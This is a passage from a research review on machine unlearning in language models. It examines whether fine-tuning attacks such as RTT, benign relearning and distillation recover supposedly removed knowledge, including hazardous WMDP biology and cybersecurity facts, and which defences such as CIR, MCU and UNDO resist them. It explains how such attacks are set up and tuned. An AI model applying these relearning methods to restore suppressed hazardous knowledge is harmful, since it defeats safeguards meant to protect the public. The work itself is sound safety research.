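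How much knowledge seems to return can also depend on the test. RMU, which scrambles activations inside the model, lowered Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and fine-tuning on the background text brought it back to 48.1%. But the grade for written answers, which RMU had lowered from 5.92 to 1.89, rose only to 2.24, and most of those answers were still a single repeated token. When Hu and colleagues zeroed out the layer that RMU had altered and then ran the same fine-tuning, the written grade rose to 4.84, while multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. The poor written answers after ordinary fine-tuning were therefore due at least partly to damage in one layer, which makes them weak evidence of how much knowledge remained in the rest of the model.

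### How closely related the text has to be

If related text revives more knowledge than gibberish does, the effect of relatedness on recovery should be measurable. Three studies have tried to measure it, and their findings conflict on which kind of relatedness matters.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, with fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to each forgotten subject. For WMDP, the most relevant is the background text from the earlier study, the next is general college biology, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like filler. They compared each model's answers with those of the original model before unlearning. The score is the share of the original answer that reappears in the same order, so 1 is a complete match. The table shows their results for models unlearned by gradient ascent.

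| Forgotten subject | After unlearning | After closely related text | After middle-grade text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on how relevant the text is. The first two rows support this, but the third, on famous people, fits less well. There, the text of middling relevance was about popular car brands, and it led to almost as much recovery as text about films and celebrities, or slightly more with another unlearning method. They also state that fine-tuning improved the score in every case, but the filler text lowered it for the famous people under all three methods they tested. A score based on shared words will also rise somewhat whenever a model goes from producing broken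 text to producing normal English, regardless of what it knows.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the comparison. BLUR trains for one pass through each of the three texts, which differ in length, so a model takes more steps on a longer text. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the others. Taking the best score is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could achieve, but it favors texts whose scores fluctuate a lot, so the filler's result may be partly luck.

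One group of researchers proposes that the sentence structure of the fine-tuning data matters more than its subject, and tested this on TOFU. After making a Llama-2 model forget ten authors, they asked it for each author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. They compared fine-tuning on two kinds of data. The first was other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for full names with the same wording as the test, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

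The questions about other authors worked better than those about the forgotten authors under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, they restored forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none even after many. This is surprising because the questions about the forgotten authors contain their names. A model could be trained on the fact that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City and still fail to name the author born there. The questions about other authors contained nothing about him. A model might produce an Arabic surname from the birthplace, but the test accepted only the exact full name.

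Recovery therefore does not simply increase with how much of the answer the fine-tuning data contains. Unlearning had probably taught the model not to respond to a certain form of question, and practice with that form on other authors reversed this for all authors. Yoon and colleagues support this explanation by comparing the weight changes that each kind of data produces. Training on questions with the same structure changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten names, which is again the condition that Hinton and Plaut identified. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the models became more resistant to this kind of recovery. The rewording may have helped remove more of the knowledge, or only taught the model to withhold it under more forms of question.

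These findings do not refute the WMDP results, in which fine-tuning on English and German background text recovered the knowledge and fine-tuning on gibberish did not. TOFU's questions follow rigid patterns, so structure may have an unusually strong effect there. Its forgotten facts are also few and separate. Evaluators who fine-tune on only one kind of text can badly underestimate what a model still knows. For example, someone who had tried only questions about the ten forgotten authors would have concluded that the unlearning succeeded.

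In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring speed by varying the amount of data as well as the kind. They put the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B through 100 rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code, which cut its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned it on text from the forget set, the retain set or an unrelated source. The table shows its accuracy on the forget set afterwards.

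| Amount of fine-tuning data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored slightly more accuracy than training on ten times as much unrelated text did. The forget-set column combines recovered knowledge with newly learned knowledge, because the model trained on some or all of the material in the test. The other two columns don't have this problem, and unrelated text still restored most of the lost accuracy.

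But the model had lost more than the forget set. In a nearly identical run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve any of a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on almost any text may help a model in this state work again. Xu and colleagues did not include a model that had never been trained on the forget set, which would probably also do fairly well on it because scientific abstracts read much alike. Their 65.7% result shows that the collapse was reversible, but not how much the model retained of the abstracts it was meant to forget.

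They also report "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%, while the model kept most of its other abilities. In a similar run, half of the retain set did little better, raising accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. Neither run used forget-set text, although a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The retain set and unrelated text were the slowest to work even on the collapsed model, so these two runs don't establish that the forgetting was irreversible.

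### Retained data and a retrained model

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forgotten data, a comparison missing from most of these experiments. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training pictures, which left their accuracy on those pictures at about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone then raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures also got about 50% of them right, but its accuracy stayed at 50%.

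Before fine-tuning, the unlearned classifiers scored the same as the retrained classifier, which had never seen the forgotten pictures, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. Fine-tuning could not have taught the unlearned classifiers the missing labels, because it included none of the forgotten pictures. They also could not have inferred the labels from the retained pictures, since the retrained classifier had learned from those same pictures and reached only 50% accuracy. Only the unlearned classifiers had earlier been trained on the forgotten pictures, so their extra accuracy must have come from traces of that training in their weights.

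The retrained classifier had probably already fitted the retained pictures, so further training on them would hardly change it, whereas unlearning had probably pushed the other classifiers away from a good fit. This would explain why only the unlearned classifiers changed, but not why they changed toward the correct labels for pictures that the fine-tuning never showed them. Without information about those labels in their weights, they should have settled at around 50% too.

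TOFU is well suited to trying the same comparison with a language model. Its never-exposed model only has to skip the fine-tuning on the forgotten authors, so it can be made without repeating the pretraining. If that model were trained on the questions about other authors' names that worked so well for Yoon and colleagues, it should learn to answer in the right form but still be unable to name the author born in Kuwait City.

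The model learned hazardous knowledge during pretraining, and no such shortcut exists there. In the WMDP experiments, a modest amount of public background text undid most of the measured effect of several unlearning methods. These experiments cannot separate how much of the recovered score came from what the model had kept, what it learned from the text, and what it inferred from the two together.

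## Fine-tuning on some forgotten facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that aims to isolate the knowledge a model has kept. They make a model unlearn a large set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them (T), and test it on the others (V). They call this attack retraining on T, or RTT. They pick facts that are largely unrelated, so learning T should not teach the model V.

RTT measures how far accuracy on V rises within a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so it is not a direct measure of relearning speed. Its advantage is that it doesn't need a never-exposed model for comparison, because such a model would stay at chance on V if the facts were truly independent. Independence also allows more fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger could train on hundreds of facts, whereas researchers using overlapping facts have to train on only a few or risk teaching the model the answers.

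### Why T must not help anyone guess V

Deeb and Roger's criterion for removal is $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, which means the weights after unlearning must not depend on the true answer. A score at or below chance doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that after unlearning, a model ranks 1948, the correct year, last among four possible founding years for the World Health Organization. The model gets the question wrong every time, but anyone who noticed the pattern could find the answer by picking its lowest-ranked option. If the correct year had been 1949, unlearning would have pushed 1949 to the bottom instead, so the weights still depend on the answer.

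RTT uses accuracy on V as a rough stand-in for this quantity. Unlearning targeted T and V together, so fine-tuning on T should also bring back any facts in V that are only hidden.

This reasoning fails if T helps anyone guess V, because a model that had never learned V would then improve too. Deeb and Roger therefore require that someone with all the other facts and the rest of the training data still could not realistically guess the one left out. Real facts rarely meet this condition perfectly. One of their questions is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model that still knows Franco died in November 1975 could work out the answer.

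High accuracy on V is strong evidence that the facts are in the weights, provided T and V are independent. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that they are gone, since a different attack might find them. Deeb and Roger express this by defining the best unlearning method as the one that does best against the best attack:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right].$$

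The attacker has the unlearned weights and T. The result is an average over random splits of the facts. RTT is only one possible attack, so its result is a lower limit on what the best attacker could recover.

### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger wanted facts that were independent, that models had already learned in pretraining, and that resembled what developers would want to remove. No single dataset was ideal in all three respects, so they used four:

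- **Years** asks for the dates of major events of the 20th century.
- **MMLU** is a standard exam covering many academic subjects. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common, and used four for T, one for V and five as the retain set.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is a reduced version of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. The original is unsuitable because some questions test a skill with the same template, and others nearly repeat each other. Two, for example, ask about the same program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger filtered so aggressively that only 785 of 3,260 questions survived, and they say that most of the discarded ones would have been fine.
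- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random birth years. It is the surest to be independent, but a model has to learn the birthdays by fine-tuning before it can unlearn them.

They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, or 628 questions, made up T, and the fifth was V.

### How the test runs

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer (RIA), which trains the model on a statement of each wrong option. In principle, if the correct answer is 1948 and RIA has taught the model to assert 1946, 1947 and 1949, an attacker who sees all four options can find the answer by elimination.

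Unlearning used plain sentences that GPT-4o wrote from the questions, while RTT and the final test used multiple-choice questions. A method therefore had to suppress the fact itself, not just the fact in one format. For the main results, Deeb and Roger considered only unlearned models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on T for six passes at each of six learning rates, and repeated this with a different part of the data as V. They averaged the two runs and kept the learning rate with the highest accuracy on V, taking the best of the six passes. Each score rests on 314 answers, so the sampling error is at most

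$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4 \times 2 \times 157}} \approx 0.055,$$

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. This figure doesn't allow for the selection of the best pass and learning rate, which makes every score slightly too high.

### Which facts came back

RMU and gradient difference greatly reduced accuracy on the three datasets of pretrained facts, and RIA reduced it less. After RTT, accuracy returned close to its original level with all three methods. To quantify this, Deeb and Roger define

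$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

The original model also goes through RTT, so the original and unlearned models get the same practice with the question format. Recovery rates for the pretrained facts were at least 88%. Linear probes find little knowledge in RMU models, yet RTT recovered most of the lost accuracy even from the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. The result therefore can't be explained by a faulty reimplementation of RMU.

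Stronger unlearning made the model much less useful in general without removing the facts. On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which is chance level, and RTT still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and RIA. An earlier draft reported that RTT recovered the birthdays. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared. They do not explain why so few entries had such a large effect.

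Deeb and Roger tentatively attribute the low recovery to fine-tuning making shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that a model stores random facts separately, so training on some does little to recover the rest. But the exact years of historical events also seem fairly separate, and models did recover those. Whatever the reason, Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it would be for pretrained ones. This also applies to TOFU, which uses fine-tuned facts about invented authors, although Hu and colleagues did recover some of the invented authors' book titles.

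The original Llama 3 could not have been trained on the birthdays, so it could also serve as a control. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a copy that had never learned them, and the highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%. Sampling error and picking the best result could explain most of the gap between this and the 25% expected by chance. Training on T therefore gives little or no help in answering V, and the low recovery rates for gradient difference and RIA mean that those models ended up close to one that never knew the facts.

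There is no such control for the three pretrained datasets, where recovery was high. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found signs that T can teach a model to guess on WMDP. Fine-tuning on other questions had raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 cybersecurity questions they looked at. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, but in only 14% of the other seven. A model could learn from T to favour long answers without knowing anything about computer security. However, seven questions are too few for a reliable comparison, and option length can't help with Years, where every option is a year. Guessing alone is very unlikely to explain recovery rates of 88%, because a model that never knew the facts would have to score almost as well as the original after fine-tuning on 628 unrelated questions.

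### Why 88% recovery does not mean 88% of the information

A recovery rate is a ratio of accuracies, and both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 64% on four-option questions. A recovery rate of 88% puts the unlearned model at 56.3%. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would give from both scores leaves

$$\frac{56.3 - 25}{64 - 25} \approx 0.80,$$

so the model has recovered about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. The sampling error in the unlearned model's score could move this figure by up to 14 points either way.

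The correction matters most when the model has relearned little. A model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 39% if the original model scores 64%, compared with 26% if the original scores 98%. Recovery rates on the birthday dataset could fall below 35% only because the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Because the rate from guessing depends on the original model's score, recovery rates are hard to compare across datasets.

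Even the corrected figure can differ from the share of the information that a model has. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two bits. A model that can always rule out two wrong options has one of those bits, or half the information, but it scores 50%, which is a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses "recovery rate" differently, to mean the accuracy after RTT minus the accuracy just before it. This difference avoids the inflated ratio but depends heavily on the starting accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports the same difference, and two of its cybersecurity results show the problem. One model rose from 20.2% to 37.2%, a gain of 17 points, and another rose from 31.7% to 43.3%, a gain of 11.6. The second model gained less but ended up with more of the knowledge, and the final accuracy matters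 more to an attacker than the gain.

### Facts hidden on purpose

Fine-tuning on T might undo only a general tendency not to answer questions of a certain kind. If a model suppressed particular people's birthdays but still output others, fine-tuning on some of the suppressed birthdays might not help it output the rest. Deeb and Roger built a model to test this.

They first froze the later half of Llama 3's layers and trained the model on the invented birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the earlier half instead and applied gradient difference to the later half. Because unlearning never changed the earlier layers' weights, it could not remove the facts from those layers and could only train the later ones to suppress them. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to withhold.

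Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on those it was meant to keep. RTT quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83% without repeated attempts. Hiding them had taken many attempts and an extensive search for settings that worked.

This result gives the birthday experiments a second reference point. RTT yields at most 31.2% when the facts were never in the weights and 83% when they are known to be present but hidden. Removal is therefore a plausible explanation when RTT yields a score near chance after ordinary gradient difference. But the hiding model is artificial, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to more natural cases.

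### When each fact is hidden separately

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts that are still in the weights. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer, training on T might restore only the facts in T, and accuracy on V would stay low.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divided the facts into sets A, B and C. They made the model unlearn A while keeping B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. They intended each stage to create its own mechanism for suppressing answers, so that fine-tuning on C would undo only the last one and leave A suppressed.

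This test used the WMDP benchmark and the model Zephyr-7B. The table shows accuracy on set A after fine-tuning on set B or C, written either as multiple-choice questions or as ordinary text.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from C | 43% | 26% |
| Questions from B | 41% | 31% |
| Text on C | 50% | 36% |
| Text on B | 48% | 44% |

With layered RMU, the same unlearned model scores between 26% and 44% on set A, depending on the fine-tuning data. An evaluator who used only questions from C would conclude that the model had lost set A, while one who used text on B would think it had kept a good deal. The text may have taught the model something about A, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since switching from questions to text on B adds 13 points for layered RMU and only 7 for ordinary RMU.

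The protection also works mainly in one direction. Fine-tuning the layered model on questions from A brings accuracy on C back to 50%, slightly more than with ordinary RMU. A random T, as in Deeb and Roger's design, would contain facts from all three sets and should undo most of the suppression. Hiding every fact separately with this method would be difficult, because the model has to distinguish between every pair of sets, and 785 sets of one fact each would form more than 300,000 pairs.

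### Methods that resist RTT

Sondej and Yang found another way to make unlearning depend on the individual fact. They argue that most methods fail RTT because they damage mechanisms that many facts share. In a small Llama model, the weight change for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Training on any capital city could then repair the shared part and restore the fact about Paris.

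In 50 unlearning runs, they found that fine-tuning reversed only the unlearning that took place after the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They believe this explains Deeb and Roger's results, since those experiments allowed much more damage. Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), is meant to avoid the damage. It identifies the patterns in a model's activations and gradients that are common to many texts and removes them before calculating each weight change, which should leave only what is specific to the fact.

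*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a similar filter to the unlearning objective itself and calls the result minor component unlearning (MCU). It separates activations into components, ordered by how much they vary across the forget text. Most unlearning methods mainly change the components that vary most, and RTT often reverses more than 90% of those changes. The paper derives an approximate formula for the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses in $T_r$ steps:

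$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance of another takes a hundred times as many steps to recover by the same fraction. The derivation treats the model as nearly linear around its original weights, so it describes the pattern more than it predicts actual step counts.

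The table gives accuracy on V before and after RTT for Llama-3.1-8B. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's unlearning objective, which disrupts the outputs of the blocks in each layer that are thought to store most facts. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) trains a model toward weights where small changes have little effect.

| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
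| None (original model) | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.2% → 28.5% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

In the best biology result, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.4%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The model kept its general abilities, with its MMLU score falling only from 65.1% to 64.5%. These results differ greatly from what Deeb and Roger found in 2024, and they show that RTT does not defeat every unlearning method on pretrained facts.

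Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Without CIR, adding MCU to MLP breaking lowered the biology score after RTT only from 58.8% to 57.5%. Adding SAM worked better than adding MCU on cybersecurity, where the model with MCU still kept about a fifth of the original model's advantage over guessing.

For biology, V has only about 29 questions, a fifth of the dataset's 144. The scores are the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. This average varies less than the percentage of correct answers, which would have a sampling error of about 16 points either way at 26.4%, but it can conceal knowledge. A model that gave the correct option 28% and each of the others 24% would score 28%, even though it ranked the right answer first every time. This is probably rare after 100 passes of fine-tuning, which tends to make a model confident, but measuring ordinary accuracy would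 show whether it happened.

The attack may also have been too weak. T had only about 115 biology questions, compared with Deeb and Roger's 628, and the published protocol mentions no search over learning rates. Deeb and Roger used an especially wide search to recover facts after RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. The MCU paper also tries a second attack, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. This recovered slightly more than RTT on biology (28.0%) and less on cybersecurity (28.7%).

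Even with a larger sample and a stronger attack, RTT could miss facts that were hidden rather than erased. CIR and MCU deliberately avoid changing what facts have in common and concentrate on what is particular to each one. Training on T would then do little to recover the facts in V, whether those changes had erased them or hidden them one at a time. The MCU paper explains the method's success by saying that fine-tuning on related facts cannot reliably reverse changes specific to the test facts. That is a reason to expect low scores on RTT, but it does not show that the weights no longer depend on the answers.

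Hiding facts this way could still be useful. Deeb and Roger point out that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires, and an attacker who has only T may be unable to recover V. Finding out whether the facts are gone would require a different test, such as fine-tuning on V itself and comparing the results with those of a model never exposed to those facts.

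## Small models trained with and without the target data

Researchers can train a never-exposed model if they work with models small enough to pretrain several times. Because they choose each model's training data, they know whether it included the target material. They can then plot the unlearned model's relearning curve beside that of a model learning the same material for the first time.

### Abilities under a wrapper

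In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only hides it. Their experiments led to the "wrapper" observation that O'Brien and colleagues later quoted. Most of their models worked on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. A model learned in pretraining to count the letter *a* in a string, and they then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count *b* instead. In some runs they gave every string exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut by counting *a* and adding one.

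Some of the fine-tuned models counted *a* badly but still had the ability to do it. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate and the shortcut was available, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their performance. Those neurons were the wrapper, a small addition that turned the old answer into the new one.

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned these models back towards counting *a*. Models whose pretraining had also included plenty of practice counting *b* counted *a* well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. When *b* had made up only 0.1% of the counting examples, this took about 3,000 steps. A control model, pretrained to count *b* but not *a*, needed 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly, and managed it only at the higher of two learning rates. The savings, meaning the share of the control's training that the other models could skip, were therefore about a third in the slow case and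 78% or more in the fast ones.

The control lacked the ability under test but had a very similar one, which makes the comparison stricter. A control that had never counted anything would also have had to learn what counting is, so part of the fine-tuned models' advantage in learning speed would have come from already knowing that.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write simple children's stories that included features such as a plot twist on request. They fine-tuned the models not to write twists, then trained them to write twists again. This time, the control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judged whether each story had a twist.

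Four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before the reverse training, so their quick recovery is not surprising. The other two are a better test because they started at the same level as the control.

| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
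| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so measuring only at the end would have shown no difference. The percentages are also imprecise. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, and with so few stories, a gap between 44% and 31% could easily be chance. The training loss is more reliable evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

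These experiments tested ordinary fine-tuning, which nobody designed to erase anything. Unlearning methods at least aim to remove knowledge, so they might do better.

### Identical outputs, different relearning speeds

Many unlearning methods try to make a model respond as if it had never seen the forget data. Lee and colleagues had a model that had never seen that data, so they could train another model to copy its responses directly. This let them test the best result that training on outputs could achieve.

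They did this in two settings. In the language setting, where Korean was the knowledge to forget, they pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a never-exposed model of the same design on the English alone. In the arithmetic setting, they trained one 300-million-parameter model on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The never-exposed model, which was the same size, got more English in place of the multiplication and division.

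They then trained the fully exposed model to match the never-exposed model's predictions, a process called distillation. For each stretch of text $x$, the never-exposed model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability, and training minimises the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\sum_v p_{\text{never}}(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{never}}(v \mid x)}{p_\theta(v \mid x)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models make identical predictions. The text $x$ included Korean in the language setting and multiplication and division in the arithmetic setting, so the exposed model learned to predict them as poorly as the never-exposed one. Lee and colleagues trained a second copy the same way, but from random weights. In both cases the divergence fell almost to zero.

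Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on the forgotten material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean and 2 million tokens in the arithmetic setting. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best score any of them had reached at each point. The copy that started from the exposed model relearned much faster than the never-exposed model at every learning rate. The copy that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same pace as the never-exposed model.

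The copy that relearned faster differed from the other copy in its starting weights, which training on Korean or multiplication had shaped. Neither behaviour nor distillation can explain its speed, because all three models gave nearly the same predictions before fine-tuning and both copies had been distilled. Both copies were also distilled on the same Korean text, but this gave the randomly initialised copy no noticeable head start, since its targets were the predictions of a model that had not learned Korean. Some of the effects of the original training must therefore have survived in the faster copy's weights, with almost no effect on its outputs.

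The controls show where the difference in the weights came from, but they don't identify the surviving information. In the Korean case, it could be grammar and vocabulary, or something much cruder, such as useful internal representations of Korean characters. Either would speed up relearning, but only grammar and vocabulary amount to knowing Korean.

In the arithmetic setting, even the never-exposed model reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under the strongest fine-tuning. This result is less impressive because the multiplication problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20. These numbers form 400 ordered pairs, so the fine-tuning and held-out test questions must have shared many products. An unlearned model could therefore reach 50% without having retained its multiplication tables.

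### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who already had a model never exposed to the target data would have no need to copy it. But the randomly initialised copy suggests a more thorough way to unlearn, which Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill. The developer first applies unlearning to the exposed model, then trains a fresh model on its outputs. The fresh model can learn only what remains in those outputs.

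The experiments used three unlearning methods, gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget text. Models unlearned with each of the three methods relearned quickly. The distilled models relearned much more slowly, and in some cases their relearning curves came close to those of the model never exposed to the target data.

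The drop in performance after unlearning was a poor measure of how much knowledge remained. Gradient difference raised the original model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, far worse than the loss of about 12.5 that would come from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Yet the unlearned model relearned Korean faster than its distilled counterpart. A loss that high shows only that the model had learned to give the correct tokens very low probability, perhaps by avoiding Korean characters altogether.

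Distillation can also pass on knowledge that the first step failed to suppress. In the arithmetic setting, the model unlearned with RMU still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for maximum entropy. RMU also did more damage to addition and subtraction, leaving accuracy at 62% instead of 80%. The model distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than those distilled from the other two, but better than the RMU model itself.

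The full procedure takes a lot of compute because the new model trains for as many steps as the original pretraining. Its main advantage over filtering is that it needs very few labels. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as material to keep or forget, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

### Partial noise as a cheaper option

To cut the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), shrinks the unlearned weights and adds random noise:

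$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is the kind of noise normally used to initialize a model, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the model starts from scratch. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

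Lee and colleagues measured how well this worked on a scale between two reference models:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{never}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the forget data. A value of 0 means that the model is no more robust than one that only went through unlearning, and a value of 1 means that it matches the never-exposed model.

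More noise made the model more robust but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a visible difference. Arithmetic needed $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the never-exposed model with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take. The strength of the noise, $\beta$, mattered much less than $\alpha$, which suggests that most of the robustness came from damaging the old weights.

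This gradual trade-off is consistent with the knowledge being spread through the weights. If it were stored in one small place, modest damage might have left it untouched in some models and destroyed it in others. The trade-off also means that UNDO can't remove most of the knowledge with little compute, at least when the damage is spread evenly over the model.

UNDO's results on the WMDP benchmark are weaker. Lee and colleagues unlearned biology or cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a published model with 2 billion parameters, using either RMU or maximum entropy. They then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no added noise, which only shrinks the weights. They attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them with different data, formats and learning rates, and reported the most successful attack on each model. They ran every attack on the UNDO models but only the most promising ones on the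 rest, so the selection did not favour UNDO.

UNDO slowed relearning in all four combinations of subject and unlearning method, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, an exam of general ability, by 4.88% on average. UNDO had a clear advantage in the Korean and arithmetic experiments, but here other methods designed to resist fine-tuning achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

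Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage. They could train on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. In the smaller experiments, repairing a model after $\alpha = 0.6$ had taken about 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. When they tried $\alpha = 0.6$ on Gemma, its MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, which is chance, and stayed there. Their explanation is plausible but untested.

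The WMDP experiments also did not include a Gemma model that had never been trained on the hazardous data. They show that relearning was slower after UNDO than after unlearning alone, but not how close the UNDO model came to one without the knowledge. Part of the slowdown could come from a loss of general ability, which may make a model learn everything more slowly.

### Taking biology out of a Wikipedia model

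In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report the most complete set of step counts from these small models. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, tried several ways of keeping biology out, and then measured how much biology text each model needed to match one trained on the full dataset.

Their own method, selective gradient masking, acts during pretraining. It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject: one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 units in the block that processes each token separately. Training then depends on the label of the text:

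- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, training is normal and all the weights can change.

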